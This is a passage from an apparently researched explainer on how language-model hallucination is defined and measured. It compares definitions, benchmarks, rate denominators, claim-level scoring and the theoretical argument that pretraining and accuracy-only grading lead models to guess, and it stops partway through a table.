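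*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) defines a hallucination as a claim that the training data does not support, explicitly including claims that are correct. The models were trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one training record can influence a model. The definition applies separately to each stage of training, so a fact that appears in the pretraining data but not in the fine-tuning data is a hallucination with respect to fine-tuning but not pretraining. This is a strange way to describe a sentence, but it suits the experiment, which measures how well a model learns facts from data it has not seen before.

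The table applies the definitions to five answers. The lucky guess is a correct birthday that appears nowhere in the training data.

| Answer | Bang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated: Tokyo held the latest Games | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learned misconception: Edison invented the light bulb | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lucky guess: a correct birthday | Yes, if absence from the data is enough | No | Yes |
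| Invention: a description of a bookstore that does not exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, when the supplied document says Mars | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The condition in the third row reflects an ambiguity in *HalluLens*. A birthday that the training data never mentions is not strictly inconsistent with that data. But the bookstore example suggests that absence is enough, because the paper's explanation is that the store is missing from the training data.

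All the definitions agree on the Mars document, where the user has said what to check the answer against, and on plain invention. So they disagree mostly about answers from memory, mainly when those answers are outdated facts, learned misconceptions or lucky guesses.

### Testing a model when its training data is secret

The training-data standard is hard to apply because developers of leading models rarely publish their training data. Even with access, a grader would have to search an enormous body of text to show that nothing in it supports a claim. Researchers who fine-tune a model can at least check the fine-tuning data, because they chose it, but everyone else needs a substitute.

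Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia for two of their three tests because they assume nearly all advanced models have trained on it. The short-answer test, PreciseWikiQA, uses 5,000 pages from a collection of 44,754 good-quality articles. A language model writes a question about one section of each page, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951, and then answers it from that section. In a sample that was checked, 97.2% of these reference answers were correct. The long-answer test, LongWiki, splits each answer into claims and compares them with Wikipedia passages. The team left out web search because it would compare the claims with the newest facts instead of with what the model had probably read.

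This substitute is reasonable, but it measures something slightly different from the definition. If Wikipedia contradicts a model's answer but an old newspaper article in the training data supports it, the answer is not a hallucination under the definition, yet PreciseWikiQA counts it as one. Like many factuality tests, PreciseWikiQA compares answers with an encyclopedia. It differs from them in that its questions cover only things the model has probably had a chance to learn.

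The third test, NonExistentRefusal, consists of questions about things that do not exist. A program mixes parts of real names to invent animals, plants and medicines, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and language models make up businesses, events and products. Since there is nothing to know about these things, any description of them is a hallucination. An invented animal is missing from both the world and the training data, so the secrecy of the training data hardly matters, and the test cannot show which standard is better.

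*PhantomBench* (2026) also uses nonexistent concepts, mainly as a stand-in for rare ones, because reliable reference answers about rare concepts are often unavailable in large numbers. In its tests, models behaved similarly on both, which is some evidence that questions about nonexistent concepts measure more than whether a model falls for trick questions.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, adopt the *HalluLens* distinction and run its three tests. They note that NonExistentRefusal records whether a model failed to abstain and does not directly identify fabricated statements. They define extrinsic hallucinations by what a model "is expected to have encountered during pretraining". This definition describes the tests realistically but gives up part of the original argument, because the standard was supposed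 to be internal to the model and now depends on outsiders guessing what the model has read.

### A definition with an adjustable standard

Liu and colleagues try to unify all these definitions in a paper first released in December 2025 and revised in June 2026. They argue that every definition already assumes some standard of truth, and that researchers should state it. A grader applies their definition in the following steps.

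1. Choose a reference world, $W = (S, \mathcal{H}, \mathcal{R})$. Here $S$ is a set of possible states of the world, $\mathcal{H}$ a set of possible histories (such as instructions and earlier dialogue), and $\mathcal{R}$ the rules that determine which combinations are allowed. In practice, $W$ may be a news article, a database, a chess position or a dated copy of Wikipedia.
2. Specify the view function, $V(W, x)$, which selects the part of the reference world that is available for the input $x$. For a summary, this is the whole article. For a question answered from memory, it is empty, although the reference world still exists.
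3. State the conflict policy, $P$, which determines which source prevails when two disagree.
4. Split the output $y$ into a set of claims, $C(y)$, and give each claim $c$ a value with the truth function, $T_{W,P}(x, c)$. The value is true, false or unknown.

The output hallucinates if at least one of its observable claims is false:

$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

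An action can imply a claim. In one example, a user tells a software agent to press the "Submit" button on a payment page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. The agent tries to click a submit button, which implies that the button exists. The conflict policy ranks the page above the instruction, so the claim is false and the agent has hallucinated.

Their Sherlock Holmes case shows that the choice of policy can determine whether a reply counts as a hallucination. The model claims that Holmes is fictional and that he has no real address. If the prompt overrides all other knowledge, the claim about the address is false, because the prompt places him at 221B Baker Street. The claim that he is fictional is unknown, since the prompt doesn't mention it. The reply is a hallucination because one false claim is enough. If real-world facts override the prompt, both claims are true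 and the reply is not a hallucination. Most readers would expect the answer "221B Baker Street", but it would arguably be a hallucination under this second policy.

The result also depends on how the claims are worded. A grader could decide that "no real address" is compatible with a fictional address, in which case the reply contradicts nothing under either policy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that whoever designs the test must still choose how to split an output into claims.

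The same method reproduces the disagreement over the Olympics. The Tokyo answer is false if the reference world is the facts of December 2024, and true if it is the training data. The framework favours neither choice. Liu and colleagues say they do not aim to proclaim one true definition, and they concede that conflict policies may be subjective. The definition is still useful because it makes the dispute explicit. A developer who announces 40% fewer hallucinations would have to say which reference world and which conflict policy the figure assumes.

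Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for errors in a model's internal picture of the world, and they exclude cases where training has rewarded confident answers despite uncertainty. But their formal rule applies only to the output, so a false birthday counts as a hallucination whether the model's internal picture is wrong or its training encouraged a guess. They also write that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements. Graders can apply the formal rule without resolving this tension, because they don't need to know what caused an error.

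### Claims that nobody can check

The three truth values matter most for claims that are neither confirmed nor refuted. Liu and colleagues illustrate them with Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. A user asks for its capital, and a retrieved document states that the country is fictional and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that two million people live in Freedonia. The two claims about Freedstadt are false. The truth value of the population claim is unknown, because no document gives a figure.

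The answer as a whole counts as a hallucination because of Freedstadt. If the model had stated only the population, the answer would not have counted, even though the model apparently made up the number. Most other definitions would count it. Li and colleagues say explicitly that presenting unverifiable details as fact, such as a quotation nobody recorded, is a factual hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* also counts responses that appear factual but that no known evidence can verify. Bang and colleagues count unverifiable answers on PreciseWikiQA as hallucinated because every question there should have an answer.

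The "unknown" value also makes it harder to fit the older definitions into the framework. Maynez and colleagues counted the summary that correctly dated the London mayoral election to 2016 as a hallucination because the article never gave the year. Under the rule above, the year is unknown, so the summary is not a hallucination. A grader could get the older result by adding a rule that the article is complete, so that anything missing from it counts as false. Liu and colleagues describe the source as complete in their summarisation example. Counting the lucky birthday guess as a hallucination would require a similar rule for the training data. The framework can therefore accommodate definitions based on lack of support only by calling some true statements false.

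Strictness about unverifiable claims can seem pedantic in commercial writing, but leniency would be dangerous in a medical record. Van Deemter describes a pilot study of computer-written advertisements, some of which added lines that the input did not support, such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere". The researchers encouraged annotators to accept these lines because a dissatisfied customer would struggle to prove them false in court.

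Any yes-or-no definition also fails to reflect how serious an error is. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a summary of a medical consultation. Falsely reporting that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, but the same error about the patient's wife probably would not. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, either error makes the whole summary a hallucination.

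### Whether the error must be confident

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, where "confident" means that the response does not explicitly express uncertainty. If a model says "I'm not sure, but maybe 3 July" and the date is wrong, it has made an error but not hallucinated by this definition. The paper excludes such errors because the hedge warns the reader to check.

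They then divide hallucinations by whether the model can give the right answer under other conditions. They ask the same question in different words, change the instructions without adding hints, and vary the randomness with which the software picks tokens. If any version produces the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call it a "confabulation". If none is correct but at least one expresses uncertainty, they do not count the case as hallucination and put it in a separate category. They used 30 rewordings per question, but found that about ten gave fairly stable labels.

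This test is another option for outsiders who cannot see a model's training data. It shows whether the model can produce the right answer without further information, though not what the model was trained on. Like *HalluLens*, it links the definition of hallucination to remedies. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 existing methods on two models, methods for correcting hallucinations worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

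The labels do not quite match the definition, however, because they apply to a question across all its versions, not to the answer the user saw. A model could confidently give the user a wrong birthday, and the case would still not count as a hallucination if the model responded "I don't know" to one rewording and got all the others wrong. Conversely, a model that said "I don't know" to the user but answered one rewording correctly would be labelled as having a semantic illusion. The scheme is therefore better suited to diagnosing a model than to counting how often users receive confident falsehoods.

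### What audits of usage found

Several audits have found little agreement on what an AI hallucination is. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. Of 3,753 records, 333 gave a definition of AI hallucination, either their own or one taken from another paper. Maleki and colleagues found no consistent definition and little agreement on the characteristics of a hallucination. Within machine translation alone, papers described hallucinated output as fluent but irrelevant, fluent but inadequate, or abnormal and unrelated to the source. Definitions were rare outside computer science until ChatGPT launched in November 2022, after which fields such as medicine began to write their own.

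Venkit and colleagues (2024) examined 103 publications on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), they too found that definitions drift, and they found a gap between researchers' definitions and affected users' experience of the problem.

The most recent audit covers 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in their titles, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Kim and colleagues found that 35% of them defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, 23 of whom said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. The sample is small, but it suggests that part of the confusion arises because researchers don't apply a distinction they already accept.

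### Objections to the word

Some critics would abandon the term "hallucination". Maleki and colleagues report two objections that Østergaard and a co-author made in the psychiatric journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. The first is that the metaphor is wrong, because a person who hallucinates perceives something without a stimulus, while a language model has no senses and its errors come from data and prompts. The second is that the word stigmatises people with schizophrenia by associating a symptom of their illness with faulty software.

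"Confabulation" is a popular alternative to "hallucination". In medicine, it refers to false accounts that a person produces to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. The term doesn't suggest perception, and it fits an invented dissertation title fairly well. But Maleki and colleagues observe that it is also a clinical term and is still associated with mental illness. They prefer "fact fabrication" for many cases. Kim and colleagues object to "confabulation" as a general term because it implies missing or inaccessible knowledge, while many errors disappear when someone rewords the question. They keep "hallucination" as the general term and use "confabulation" for one kind.

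Hicks and colleagues (2024) propose calling the output of language models "bullshit" rather than "hallucination", using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. On this view, a language model is indifferent to the truth, whereas a liar tries to hide it and someone who hallucinates misperceives it. This is a claim about how models produce text, so it applies equally to correct answers. A correct birthday is also bullshit if the model produced it in the same way as a wrong one. The term may therefore describe the process well, but a grader cannot use it to decide which outputs to count as errors.

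Müller and colleagues take such criticisms seriously but reply that a new name would not help solve the problem of measurement, since users would still encounter confident falsehoods and have to decide what to do about them. Liu and colleagues add that the term is now too entrenched to replace. Dictionary.com made "hallucinate" its 2023 word of the year after searches for it rose by 46%.

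## How is a hallucination rate calculated?

A hallucination rate is the number of outputs, or parts of outputs, that a grader judged hallucinated, divided by a total. That total can be all the questions, only the questions the model tried to answer, all the claims in its answers, or something else. The same outputs can therefore give several quite different but correctly calculated rates.

### The steps of a measurement

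1. Choose the prompts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, some famous and some obscure. The mix affects the result. Wikipedia supported about 80% of what ChatGPT wrote about the best-known people but only 16% for the most obscure.
2. Decide whether the model may use tools and whether it may abstain. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, allow no tools and tell each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.
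3. Collect the outputs under fixed settings, such as how much the model reasons before it answers. In a test built on three-turn conversations, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, found that GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions was 46% with reasoning switched off and 26% at the highest setting.
4. Choose the unit, which may be an answer, a claim or a conversation. Fan and colleagues count claims in law, medicine and research but whole responses in programming. If a judge searched the web for one function in isolation, it could report an invention when the code had defined that function a few lines earlier.
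5. Choose the reference. An answer key is enough for short questions. For long answers, Min and colleagues used Wikipedia, while Fan and colleagues make the model cite its sources, then check that each source exists and that it supports the claim. In one case, a model cited a real paper on the SimpleQA test but said that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper in fact requires answers that do not change over time, so the claim failed.
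6. Grade the outputs. This is slow for people. Two postgraduates needed about ten hours for some 120 claims in Fan and colleagues' study. Most researchers therefore use a judge model, which reads the output and the reference and returns a label. Its mistakes end up in the rate. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an audit confirmed at best about half of the claims that an automatic verifier had flagged.
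7. Divide the number of hallucinated units by the chosen denominator.

A percentage is hard to interpret if the developer does not report these choices. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra with a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark". Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the figure changed to 2% that afternoon and later went back to 4.2%. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is about as large as the rate itself. Two Stanford researchers complained that the model's technical documentation did not give the number of test items. A measured rate of 4.2% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 points either way with 500 items, and about 0.6 points with 5,000.

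It is also unclear what the benchmark measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the 4.2% rate without defining it, next to 12.2% for the previous model. Elsewhere, the announcement describes a test of misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, on which Astra did about three times better than its predecessor, matching the ratio of the two rates. If this is the same test, the 4.2% does not measure how often Astra invents a birthday or a dissertation title.

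### Three denominators for short answers

Suppose a grader sorts the answers to a set of short questions into four groups: $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, the answer to a question about the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 to one decimal place. They grade "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

Researchers divide the incorrect answers by at least three different totals:

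$$\text{wrong over all questions} = \frac{i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{wrong over attempted answers} = \frac{i}{c+p+i}$$

$$\text{wrong over non-correct responses} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

A hallucination rate can be calculated in three ways. The first is the share of all questions that the model answers falsely. The second is the share of the model's answers that are false, leaving out questions it didn't answer. The third counts only the questions the model failed to get right, and is the share of those where it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or an admission that it didn't know. AA-Omniscience reports this third rate as its hallucination rate.

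AA-Omniscience also has a net score, which adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer and ignores the rest:

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The score runs from −100 to 100. The table applies all these measures to two imaginary models that answer the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 30 |
| Partially correct | 5 | 0 |
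| Incorrect | 25 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong over all questions | 25% (25 of 100) | 20% (20 of 100) |
| Wrong over attempted answers | 27.8% (25 of 90) | 40% (20 of 50) |
| Wrong over non-correct responses | 62.5% (25 of 40) | 28.6% (20 of 70) |
| Net score | 35 | 10 |

Model B has the lower hallucination rate as a share of all questions, and a much lower one as a share of non-correct responses. Model A has the lower rate as a share of attempted answers, a better net score and twice the accuracy. Either developer could truthfully advertise the lower hallucination rate by choosing which share to report.

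Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer scores one point and a wrong one loses $k$ points. Model A then scores $60 - 25k$ and model B scores $30 - 20k$, so B comes out ahead only if $k$ is greater than 6. That may be realistic for questions about drug doses, but probably not for a pub quiz. The net score sets $k$ at 1. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models they tested. They suggest that a later version could lower the penalty to half a point.

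The third rate can also rise when a model improves. If model A learned the answers to the ten questions on which it abstained, it would have 70 correct answers and still 25 wrong ones. Its rate over non-correct responses would rise from 62.5% to 83.3%, because the denominator would shrink from 40 to 30. This rate is therefore best read together with accuracy. Multiplying it by the share of questions the model did not get right gives the rate over all questions. In the original AA-Omniscience results, for example, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly.

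Real models, like the imaginary ones, rank differently depending on the measure. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate.

Other tests use the second denominator. SimpleQA reports "correct given attempted", which *OpenHuEval* (2025) writes as $c/(c+i)$. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share of attempted answers that were wrong. SimpleQA has no partial grade. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) explains that an incomplete answer that contradicts nothing counts as not attempted. Under that rule, model A's five partial answers would drop out of the denominator and its rate would be 25 of 85, or 29.4%.

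OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of all SimpleQA questions incorrectly. The same results give a rate of 54% when wrong answers are divided by attempted answers, and 33% when they are divided by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. AA-Omniscience uses the last of these denominators.

Bang and colleagues also divide by attempted answers in PreciseWikiQA, their short-answer test based on Wikipedia, and they publish the refusal rate alongside. Llama-3.1-405B answered wrongly in 27% of its attempts and GPT-4o in 45%, but these rates don't show how often each model refused to answer. Llama refused 57% of the questions and GPT-4o refused 4%, so GPT-4o answered 53% of all questions correctly, compared with Llama's 32%. As a share of all questions, the gap in wrong answers is wider, at about 12% for Llama and 43% for GPT-4o.

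### Counting claims in long answers

In Min and colleagues' study, a ChatGPT biography contained 35 separate facts on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A yes-or-no label for the whole biography would treat one wrong date like a completely invented life. Min and colleagues therefore score each answer in three steps. They split it into claims, which they call "atomic facts". They check each fact against a chosen source, in their case Wikipedia. Then they divide the number of supported facts, $s$, by the total number of facts, $n$:

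$$f(y) = \frac{s(y)}{n(y)}$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over every answer $y$ it gave, leaving out prompts on which it abstained. ChatGPT scored 58% and PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, scored 71.5%.

Annotators could label a fact irrelevant to the prompt, and the published counts show that irrelevant facts lower the score just as unsupported ones do. Subtracting the score from 100% therefore overstates the share of unsupported facts. PerplexityAI's score was 28.5 points short of 100%, with about 12 points due to unsupported facts and 16 to irrelevant ones, many of which were copied from search results.

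A hallucination rate can be averaged over answers or calculated over all claims together, and the two methods can give different results. If one answer has two claims, one of them false, and another has 18 claims, all true, the answers' rates are 50% and 0%, which average 25%. The rate over all 20 claims is 5%. The results differ because averaging over answers gives a claim in a short answer more weight than a claim in a long one.

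FActScore also gives every fact equal weight and assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports it. That second assumption is fairly close to true for biographies, but often fails for explanations and advice. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed a successor for such texts in *VERISCORE*. It extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and skips statements such as a comparison of the plant pigment betacyanin to a superhero cape. It then searches Google for each claim and has a language model judge whether the results support it.

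Song and colleagues also show how splitting sentences into claims can distort a score. SAFE, an earlier method that also uses Google, split one sentence into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. A grader who rejected only the last would record one unsupported claim out of four, but one out of one if the sentence had been kept whole.

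An unsupported claim can still be true. When three people checked 320 claims against search results, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for only 2.8%. The other 42% were inconclusive, often because the claim was too vague to check or because no result mentioned some part of it. Song and colleagues counted both the contradicted and the inconclusive claims as unsupported, about 45% in total. The share of false claims is surely lower than that, since some of the inconclusive claims must be true. But it is probably higher than 2.8%, because ten search results will often fail to mention an invented detail.

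A model can improve its share of supported claims by writing less. To discourage this, SAFE and VeriScore combine precision, the share of claims that are supported, with a measure of whether the answer contains enough of them:

$$P = \frac{s}{n}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{s}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Song and colleagues set $K$ at the median number of claims that models produced for that kind of prompt. Suppose $K$ is 20. An answer with five claims, all supported, has $P = 1$ and $R = 0.25$, for a score of 0.40. An answer with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, has $P = 0.8$ and $R = 1$, for a score of 0.89. The second answer scores more than twice as high, although it contains five unsupported claims and the first contains none. $F_1@K$ therefore measures useful factual content, and subtracting it from 1 does not give a hallucination rate. Fan and colleagues instead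 draw five claims at random from each response, so that long and short responses count about equally, and report hallucinated claims as a share of those they could verify.

Checking every claim takes a lot of time and computation. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), running VeriScore on a typical 14-sentence answer takes about 60 calls to models and search engines and 100 seconds. VeriFastScore saves time by searching for evidence sentence by sentence and checking the claims together. *EAVer* (2026) reduces the work further by grouping related claims, searching only when the checking model is uncertain, and reusing evidence. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the judge.

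### From claims to whole answers

A low rate per claim can go with a high rate per answer. If each claim has probability $q$ of being false and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one false claim is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with 20 claims has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, chance of containing at least one error. With five claims the chance is 23%, and with 40 it is 87%. A developer could describe the same model as accurate in 95% of its claims or as making at least one error in most of its longer answers.

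*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) gives both rates for eight combinations of a language model and a search method. The table shows four of these combinations, tested on 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. A claim counts as hallucinated if the evidence contradicts it or does not support it. The last column applies the formula to the average number of claims.

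| Model and search method | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with at least one | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, by keyword | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 24% |
| GPT-4, by meaning | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 19% |
| GPT-4, by keyword | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, by keyword | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 39% |

The first two systems produced flawed answers equally often because GPT-5's rate per claim was half as high but its answers were more than twice as long. GPT-4 with keyword search had a lower rate per claim than Llama but a higher rate per answer, though the difference was only two answers out of 149. The formula estimates the share of flawed answers well for the GPT systems but overestimates it for Llama, probably because Llama's errors tended to fall in the same answers.

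Errors in a conversation are even less likely to be independent, because the model's earlier mistakes become part of its input. Fan and colleagues found that, depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared in later turns. They averaged the hallucination rate over the three turns. Counting each conversation with any error as a failure would give a higher figure.

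Some developers count an answer as flawed only if it contains a serious error. OpenAI reports that, on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. The responses averaged about 7.5 claims, so if errors were independent, roughly 29% of responses would have contained at least one incorrect claim. The 4.8% figure may be lower partly because errors cluster in the same responses, but probably more because it excludes responses with only minor errors.

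The rate per answer is more useful to a lawyer who will rely on every sentence, because one bad claim can spoil a filing. The rate per claim better indicates how much an editor would have to correct. Neither rate is fair to both long and short answers. *HalluScore*, an Arabic-language test from 2026, shows the problem with giving each response a single label. Claude models that wrote 22 to 25 words per answer had comparatively low rates of factual hallucination but more partly wrong answers than GPT models that wrote five to eight.

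### How a classifier scores a summary

A summary can be checked against its source text, so nobody has to search for evidence. Researchers often do this with a classifier, a model that returns a label or a probability instead of prose. A common kind is trained to judge entailment, which means estimating whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The company Vectara uses a classifier for its leaderboard of summarising models.

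The text about the Ebola vaccine says that the FDA approved the first one in 2019 after successful trials. A model might summarise it as "The FDA approved Merck's Ebola vaccine in 2014, after successful trials." The program splits this summary into claims and pairs each one with the source. The classifier then estimates the probability that the source supports each claim. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

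| Claim | Relation to the source | Probability of support |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA approved an Ebola vaccine. | Supported | 0.98 |
| The vaccine is Merck's. | Left open | 0.10 |
| The approval came in 2014. | Contradicted | 0.02 |
| Successful trials came first. | Supported | 0.95 |

If the researcher sets the threshold at 0.5, two of the four claims fail and the rate for this summary is 50%. The claim about Merck fails even though it is true. If only contradictions count, the rate is 25%.

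The researcher has to combine the four numbers to get one verdict for the whole summary. Their average is 0.51, so the summary would just pass despite the wrong year. If the researcher uses the lowest number instead, the summary clearly fails. Many programs skip the splitting and give the classifier the whole summary at once. This is quicker, but *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues that it also lets isolated errors get lost among the correct statements around them. The paper's system checks claims one at a time and instructs the model that extracts them to copy the wording exactly. Otherwise that model might change "2014" to "2019" while rephrasing, and the error would never reach the classifier.

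A general-purpose language model can do the same job from written instructions. *PRISM* (2026) asks its judge model to list the factual claims in a summary, then divide the number of hallucinated claims by the total. In its example, one hallucinated claim out of five gives a rate of 0.2. This method needs no specially trained classifier, but the judge may split one summary into finer claims than another, which changes the denominator and can change the rate.

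With either method, the rate for a whole test is usually the share of summaries or the share of claims that fail. A model that copied one sentence from every source would score close to zero on both, so the rate is hard to interpret without also measuring how much of the source the summaries cover.

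## Why do more capable models still state falsehoods?

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why models trained on more text still state falsehoods. Pretraining leads a model to guess at facts it could not have learned, and most of the tests that developers use to compare finished models reward guessing. The argument first appeared as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

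### Why pretraining produces errors

Models repeat some of the falsehoods in their training texts. But Kalai and colleagues prove that base models would make errors even if every training text were true. Their proof links writing valid text to the easier task of sorting strings of text into valid ones and errors.

In the sorting task, half of the strings come from the same source as the training texts, so they are valid, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the sorter. A researcher looks up the probability that the model assigns to a string and labels the string valid if that probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") be the share of strings that this rule mislabels. The model's probability of generating an error then satisfies

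$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid strings and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the rule's mistakes with the errors the model generates. If the rule labels an error as valid, that error has a weight of $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ in the sorting task, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is more than twice that weight. If the rule rejects a valid string, the model gave that string a low probability. A calibrated model gives its low-probability strings about the same total probability as the training source does. The valid strings among them can have a combined probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, so nearly all the rest must be on errors.

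Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data, and the only possible strings are the 365 sentences that name a date. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the sorting task, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$. Since $\delta$ is zero, the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

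$\delta$ is the difference between how often training texts and the model's own outputs have a probability above the threshold. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could reduce its training loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down. Post-training can undo this. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. The bound is therefore much more informative about base models than about finished chatbots.

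### Why facts that appear once matter

Kalai and colleagues next consider facts that follow no pattern, so that knowing one person's birthday does not help to predict another's. They call a question a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, $N$. For birthdays, with a probability of at least 99%,

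$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \delta - \varepsilon_N - \frac{2}{364}, \qquad \varepsilon_N = \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where 364 is the number of wrong dates for each birthday, and $\varepsilon_N$ is a margin for chance that shrinks as the training data grows.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* summarises the result with the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact minimum for a perfectly calibrated model is lower, at about 18% with 100 million training examples and only about 8% with one million.

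Facts seen once matter, even if the model has memorised them, because they indicate how many facts it has never seen. The idea comes from an estimator by Alan Turing. If 20 of a naturalist's first 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 20%. A calibrated base model imitates its training source, so it states unseen birthdays about as often as the source would, but it has to guess them. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so in this simplified setting the best achievable error rate is close to the floor.

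The bound is not useful for facts that the data repeats, such as country capitals, which models rarely get wrong. It also does not explain all errors. Models often invent academic references, even though real ones usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

Better models can avoid errors of this second kind. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" across ten trials. One difficulty is that the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. However, reasoning cannot supply a person's birthday if the training data omits it.

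*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala (2024), from which the birthday result comes, assumes that a fact is whatever the source of the training documents can contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. This is a strict version of the training-data standard in *HalluLens*. The later papers instead divide plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and assume that the training data contains no errors.

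### Why scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know a birthday, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer gets one point and everything else gets zero, guessing averages 0.3 points and abstaining gets zero. If a wrong answer loses one point instead, guessing averages $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ points, so abstaining is better.

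More generally, let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right and $L$ the penalty for a wrong one. Answering beats abstaining if

$$p - (1-p)L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, set $t = L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The table shows what two guesses are worth under different thresholds. (The preprint gives the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2, but the formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* version.)

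| Confidence threshold | Penalty for an error | Value of a guess with a 30% chance | Value of a guess with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
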